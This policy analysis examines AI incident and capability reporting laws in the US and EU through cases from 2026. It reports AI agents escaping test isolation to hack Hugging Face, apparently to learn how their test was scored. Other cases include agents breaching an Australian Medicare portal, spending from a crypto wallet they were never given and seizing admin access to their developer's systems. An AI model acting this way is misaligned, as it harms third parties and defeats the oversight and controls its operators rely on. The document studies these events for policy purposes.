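No published rule set when the companies or the government had to end the secrecy. Rumours were circulating that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. In the EU, a company loses its right to delay disclosure once a sufficiently accurate rumour circulates, but these rumours were exaggerated, and a company might have argued that they did not qualify. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. The agency deserves credit for this, because it also breaks codes and could have benefited from keeping the weaknesses secret.

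### The pause

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA, according to Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). The joint statement two days later did not mention a pause. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who said that Google had paused as well, one of whom said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei wrote the same weekend that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

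In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If the sources are right, much of this research had stopped, an important fact that readers would not have guessed from the statement.

The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in publishing discoveries, which she distinguishes from slowing the research that produces them. She argues that when a discovery threatens systems in use, people need time to understand it and protect themselves. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers.

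Goldwasser opposes slowing the research because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Stopping those attempts would leave weaknesses in place and defenders unaware of them. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

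According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A discovery held in confidence could still be stolen, which is an argument against making it at all. The strength of that argument depends on how soon others would make the discovery themselves. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for cryptography, which is uncertain, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the time that American defenders had.

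A pause may also discourage later reports. A company that tells the government about a surprising ability and is then asked to stop work could test less in future, just as governments may do less disease surveillance when they expect to suffer for what they find.

The NSA is considering going further. Reuters' sources said it might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and require that it see any significant findings first. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the work instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

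A right to a first look would be a disclosure trigger for one kind of AI capability. Reuters could not establish whether it would be a formal requirement or which agency would enforce it. The proposals as reported also set no limit on how long the NSA could keep a finding from the public.

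## What must AI developers report today?

As of December 2026, laws in the United States and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents, but require much less reporting about what their models can do. No US law requires a developer to alert the government as soon as it finds that a model can do something new and dangerous. The EU has one such duty, which in practice depends on how much computing power went into training the model.

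### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic).

All three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

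1. Someone accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk (defined below) becomes reality and does harm.
3. A frontier model escapes control, and someone is killed or physically injured as a result.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

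A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

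The first three categories require harm, so if a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. The fourth requires no harm, but it doesn't cover a model that deceives its users rather than its developer.

The legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But none of the four categories of reportable incident covers the emergence of a capability by itself.

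### Deadlines and penalties in the states

California's law is the only one of the three already in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
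| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the attorney general |

The Illinois reporting period, described in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is shorter than California's and starts earlier. Suppose a developer's logs give it good reason on 3 March to believe that an incident has occurred, and its investigators confirm this on 22 March. In Illinois the report is due on 6 March. California's SB 53 counts from the discovery of the incident but does not define the term. The company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March, which would make the report due on 6 April, and the state could argue that discovery came on 3 March.

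A 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require harm. A developer that foresees the first death may therefore have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

The usual report is brief. California's reporting form must ask for the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A California developer that learns more "may" amend its report, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same option in New York. But nuclear plants must update their first reports, and so must listed companies that report a cyberattack.

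California exempts the reports from public records requests, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Starting in 2027, the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. New York will publish its own starting in 2028.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is therefore less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

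### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the American one, because one serious injury can be enough.

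The Act sets no number of days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act.

| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

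The days are counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day category would catch the theft of weights that the American definition misses. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidance is not binding. A company that has not signed could argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the harms listed in the Act.

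Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in after finding OpenAI's disclosure of it insufficient. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident.

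### Did the White House make reporting mandatory?

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 9 October 2026) reported that Trump administration officials were now requiring AI companies to report security incidents and fix them. Anthropic had just told the government that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a live State Department website during testing.

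The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process "is not optional". Their statement, which the article reproduces in full, cites no statute or regulation that creates this duty. It does not define an incident, so a company could not tell from it whether a particular event was reportable. It also sets no deadline in hours and names no penalty.

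The task force did refer to an agreement that six leading AI companies had signed with President Trump in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An earlier White House framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents involving unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

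At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to design the system companies will use to report incidents.

The next day three federal agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and, in doing so, compromises the limits or oversight its operator had set. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for reporting both.

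This definition covers far more than the state laws do, but it leaves out cases where an outsider directs the model. If a hacker tricks an agent into stealing files, the theft doesn't count as a control incident, though Michael's system is also supposed to cover hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards).

As late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reports that in mid-November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report voluntarily. The item relies on an unnamed official. If it is right, the White House was by then encouraging companies to report.

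The October statement is best understood as a political demand. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill have good reasons to comply, but there is no published rule on how to do so.

Federal guidance could still become binding through California. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to report under the federal document would then violate California law if it failed to follow that document.

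### What California learns about capabilities

SB 53 does not require a developer to report a dangerous capability when it finds one, but the state does get some information about capabilities. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. New York and Illinois have adopted similar requirements.

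The reporting schedule is loose. If a developer discovers on 2 January that an internal model can help make a biological weapon, and its next summary is due on 31 March, the state may not find out for 88 days. The developer can also choose "another reasonable schedule" instead of the three-month interval, as long as it tells the office in writing.

A summary also depends on the developer having made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may skimp on assessments or skip them if the law sets no minimum standard. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess the risks of internal use, but they write the framework themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's basic approach as letting companies design their own risk management and having public bodies check their claims. For internal use, however, the office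 has little to check beyond a summary.

Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal models. If a state office learns that a model can help make a weapon, the federal government is usually better placed to act.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. This gives the public some information about capabilities, but only at release, and until then the developer can often stay silent. However, it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a rule that resembles the ban on half-truths in US securities law.

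SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they do not have to wait for an incident.

### Counting computing power

The EU requires something closer to a capability notification. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will.

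Few people could agree on exactly when a model reaches that level, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has reached it. A developer can calculate this in advance. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. Training on them would pass the EU's threshold after about 29 days and California's, which is ten times higher, after about 289 days.

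The notice can therefore reach the Commission before anyone can test the finished model. A developer may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users.

The Commission learns from a notice based on computing power that a powerful model exists or is coming, but not whether it can, for example, break a widely used cipher. Companies that have signed the code of practice must give the AI Office a fuller report on a model's capabilities and risks by the time they release it. Both duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

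The US federal government once planned to collect both kinds of information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies were to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, which would have shown the government what the models could do.

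The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary (2026). Federal testers may discover a dangerous capability if the developer gives them this access.

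### What developers have promised

Large developers must state in their frameworks how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 does not require them to notify anyone promptly when a model crosses a threshold, but some have promised to do so.

In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It therefore didn't have to tell them about the capability if it believed its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provided for publishing test results with major releases, but did not contain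 a comparable promise to alert a government.

These promises come closest to a capability notification, because what a model can do triggers the notice. But the developer sets and applies the threshold itself, and it can change the promise. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

SB 53 makes it slightly harder for large AI developers to change their promises. A large developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under the law must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. California can also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise to notify a government becomes enforceable if the framework includes it. This may encourage companies to leave such promises out or describe them as aims.

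### One model under all the rules

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code decides on 1 March to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sell it in the United States and Europe. The developer finishes training on 1 July and starts using the model internally. On 1 August, testers give the model new software tools and find that it can take over a water plant's control systems by itself. The developer adds safeguards and releases the model on 1 November. On 1 December, a criminal gets round the safeguards and uses the model to tamper with a town's water, seriously injuring three people. The developer learns of this the same day.

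The table assumes that all three state laws are in force.

| When | Report | What the authorities learn |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 March | EU notice based on computing power | A powerful model is coming |
| August | Notice to a government, if the company has promised one for this capability | What the model can do |
| Around 30 September | State summaries of risk from internal use | The risk, if the company has assessed it |
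| 1 November | Public report in California and a fuller report to the AI Office | The company's assessment of the released model |
| By 16 December | EU serious incident report | Three people have been hurt |
| Probably never | State reports of a critical safety incident | Nothing |

The states would probably receive no incident report because the attack fits none of the four categories. The criminal used the model without touching its weights, and three injuries are far too few to count as a catastrophe. The model did what the criminal wanted, so nobody lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer.

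The EU's first notice would be early and hard to dispute, but it would not mention water plants. Only a notice in August would give the plants' operators time to prepare, and no law requires the company to send one.

Suppose a competitor reaches the same capability with 5 × 10²⁴ operations by training more efficiently. Its model is below both the European and American thresholds. Unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, none of the legal duties in the table applies to it, even after the three people are hurt.

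## Did the AI reporting rules catch the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known case of unreleased AI systems carrying out a cyberattack on their own. Of the three states with reporting laws, only California had one in force at the time, and its officials concluded that the law did not cover the attack. The public learned about this and similar incidents through channels other than these laws.

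### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent had conducted it from start to finish. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August.

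According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack. A reporting deadline that ran from the developer's own discovery would therefore have started running only then.

Nobody was hurt, so three of the four categories of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 don't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and an incident must meet every element of that category to qualify. Arnold and Llerena go through the elements one at a time.

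The rule applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may only have been trying to solve the task by any available means. Deception usually depends on what the deceiver intends and hides, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

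The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but had designed it to measure hacking skills on a specific task in a controlled setting. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably meets this requirement.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest requirement to meet. An agent that can hack on its own could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in AI models increase the damage they could do. The break-in injured no one and caused limited financial loss, far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage specified in the law.

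Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California has since said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The EU's rules came closer to covering it, because OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

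### Knowing the answer before reporting

To decide whether SB 53 requires a report, a developer has to establish whether its model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that this takes a good investigation, so the developer must already know what the report is meant to reveal.

It can take time to establish why agents acted as they did. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. In August, METR reported that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. This difference could affect whether a lawyer concludes that the agents deceived OpenAI, and the law allows only 15 days to report an incident. The operator of an American nuclear plant with similar doubts about a fault would report it and withdraw the report later if necessary.

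Even if OpenAI had filed a report, officials would have learned little from California's short form. Arnold and Llerena list what else officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

### The earlier incidents

There had been similar incidents, although OpenAI says it did not know about many of them in July. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI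 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, and notes that the incident did not clearly fit the EU code's categories for security breaches or serious harm.

OpenAI then published its own voluntary reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, along with six cases. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. None of these has to cause harm to qualify, so the framework is much broader than SB 53.

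*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. The earliest dated from January, and most had happened in May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face. In one, a model completing a test on 26 June found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

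OpenAI did not learn of three of the four cases it added that week until August or September, two or three months after they happened. A law whose reporting deadline ran from discovery would not have counted any of that delay. The newest of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, and OpenAI added it to its page within ten days. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation runs. That may explain the improvement, though one quick disclosure is weak evidence that there has been one.

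### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. Investigators have found no evidence that it reached personal information. The table shows how long news of the breach took to spread. It is based on government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and on the date of the prime minister's announcement.

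| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From then until the public knew | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach while looking back through billions of agent runs. About four weeks later, it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. His own government was also slow, with a delay of nine days. Under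 the International Health Regulations (IHR), by contrast, every country has an office that the WHO can reach at all hours.

SB 53 would not have helped Australia much even if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident. The report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But it would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victim.

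### What prompted the disclosures?

| Incident | How OpenAI found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim told it | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's |
| German wiki | Not publicly known | Outside researchers' report |
| Medicare portal | A review of past agent runs | The Australian government's announcement |
| Most of the 19 published cases | Often long after the event | OpenAI's choice |

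No AI reporting law appears to have prompted any of these disclosures. California keeps incident reports confidential and has not yet published its first annual summary, so developers may have reported other incidents that the public doesn't know about.

OpenAI had some choice in disclosing the 19 cases, but it was also under pressure. It published its framework twelve days after the researchers exposed the wiki posts. A coalition of state attorneys general had also been demanding information about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. One company's disclosure can also prompt others. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's July announcement.

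### The campaign to amend SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposal would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

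The word "could" is an improvement, because the developer would not have to wait for harm before reporting. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach. But it would leave out the wiki, where the agents wrote posts rather than stealing secrets. It would also leave out any attack on OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI is not a third party. California's complaint describes one such attack, in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Such an attack is at least as alarming as the copying of a third party's files.

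The state has so far responded with recommendations, which Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement does not specify which further incidents companies would have to report. Until the legislature acts, the definition that did not cover the Hugging Face attack remains in force, and New York and Illinois will start using the same definition in January.

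### The lawsuit

Two days before that announcement, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. Like the SEC's cases over cyberattacks, the suit is largely about what the company did and told people, rather than late reporting.

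According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both numbers are right, the public had heard about at most a third of them. The state learned the total by opening an investigation, and it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about.

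These are allegations, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as losing control. A minor episode may count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general.

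OpenAI may have broken a different part of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argues that OpenAI promised in May to rate every new model's risk of escaping human control, then released several models without the ratings. OpenAI says it is confident it complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). One of the models came out in June, so if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI should have published an assessment of this risk shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

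### A stress test with ten incidents

A rule that missed the Hugging Face attack might still catch other incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applies it to ten cases. The paper assesses the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the attack.

Their framework has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether any exclusion applies, such as one for military uses. Some events then go straight to the highest level even if nobody has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. For everything else, the assessor looks for related incidents, rates the harm, and considers whether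 it could spread across borders or become irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | Espionage by state-sponsored hackers using Claude; sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert: share information or offer help | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
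| Discard: no international response | An alleged poison plot with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The researchers discarded the school shooting at the opening question because AI did not cause the attack and was only a possible means of detecting it. Many people would still want a company to report what it had seen.

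From the exercise and from reading the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults that cause reporting rules to miss incidents.

Most incident categories in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply only after harm has occurred. A developer may know that its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief does with them, so it can't tell when the theft becomes reportable. The researchers would require a report before any harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They compare this to the requirement that countries always report certain diseases to the WHO.

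A reporting rule that assesses incidents one at a time can miss severe harm that builds up from many smaller incidents. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. If each image counts as a moderate harm, such a rule would never reach its threshold for a severe one. It could also miss a long series of small escapes by one developer's agents. An EU law on financial firms' computer systems avoids this problem by requiring firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

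The EU's AI Act counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident. This definition is untestable in practice, because a developer would have to list those laws, decide what breaks each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to test but so high that they exclude a hack that seriously distresses 10,000 people. The EU's financial rules use lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000.

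**The rules treat continuing conditions as single events.** OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in their conversations with ChatGPT. This incident has no start date. A rule triggered by the harm itself would either always apply, making reports meaningless, or never apply. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies report abnormal changes instead, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. If 0.07% of users normally showed these signs and the tolerance were 0.1%, a rise to 0.12% would require a report. Companies would first have to agree on what to count and collect enough data to know what is normal.

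The first fault is the best supported, because anyone can find it by reading the laws, and the Hugging Face attack later confirmed it. The ten results are weaker evidence, because the researchers tested their own framework on cases they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They did not check the ten cases one by one against SB 53 or the AI Act, so the exercise does not show what share of incidents those laws miss or how many false alarms a broader rule would cause.

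Two of the five escalations also look doubtful under the framework's own rules. The severity test requires Level 4 harm, and the researchers say that the Grok images and the psychological harm passed it once they had grouped the individual cases. But they also report that neither scored above Level 3 in any category when they used numerical descriptions of each level. They evidently thought both were serious enough to escalate despite those scores.

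The framework would probably have escalated the Hugging Face attack immediately, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. It is less certain that the framework would have escalated the Medicare breach. The researchers also classified the agent's attack on a software maintainer as a loss of control, but that incident led only to an alert.

### The case for narrow triggers

A narrow trigger takes less work to comply with. In the first days of an incident, the people who understand it best are also trying to stop it, and writing a report takes them away from that work. Arnold and Llerena accept that rapid reporting can interfere with the response. They suggest that a company could send a simple notice at first and a full account once the incident is over.

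A more serious concern is that a low reporting threshold could produce too many reports to handle. AI agents act far more often than nuclear plants break down. If one run in a million crossed the threshold, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Somebody would have to sort the reports, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. But developers can do some of the sorting before they report. If all of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control happened in 2026, reporting each one would produce fewer than two reports a week, which a small office could read.

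Early reports can also lead people to blame a company before anyone understands what happened. They can prompt governments to react too soon, which *Trust but Verify* warns may entrench policies that don't work. OpenAI published more than SB 53 required, and according to Boone, California's lawsuit cites some of its publications as evidence against the company. This may discourage other companies from being open.

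These are good reasons for caution about requiring long or public reports, but they do not justify SB 53's high threshold, because California asks for only a few lines and keeps them confidential. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting duty this light can cover many more events, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They also propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

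They go too far in suggesting that events like the Hugging Face attack could have more relaxed deadlines. A later deadline might have done little damage in July, because the victim already knew. But Services Australia did not know about the Medicare breach, and the weakness in its portal was still there when its staff checked in mid-September, almost three months after OpenAI's agent had used it.

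## Which features of the three systems carry over to AI capabilities?

The AI laws now in force mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Listed companies, nuclear operators and health ministries often have to report before anyone is hurt, so their rules are a better starting point for capability notifications. The table compares these rules on the six parts of a trigger. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) lists almost the same parts for a system that would collect reports of harm from AI.

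| Part | Listed companies (US) | Nuclear plants (US) | Outbreaks | Fit to AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A list, partly dependent on materiality | A list of faults and shutdowns | Any two of four broad criteria | Broad criteria fit best, because nobody can list every new ability |
| Who judges | The company | The operator, with inspectors on site | The government, which the WHO can question | The developer, which few people can contradict |
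| Clock | Four business days, in some cases from the company's own decision | One to eight hours, usually from the event | 24 hours after an assessment that should take at most 48 | Has to run from a test result, because the ability has no date |
| Recipient | The public | The regulator | The WHO | An authority first |
| Content | The facts and their likely effect on the business | A short call, then a written report | The known facts, then updates | A short notice, then updates |
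| Consequence of silence | SEC penalties, and lawsuits if the company misled investors | Penalties from the regulator | No penalty, but others may reveal the outbreak | Penalties, because exposure is unlikely |

The recipient and content of a disclosure carry over with little change. A developer could send a government office a few lines about a surprising result and add details later, much as a health ministry does with an outbreak. It is harder to define the event that triggers disclosure and to decide who should judge it.

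### A test written for investors

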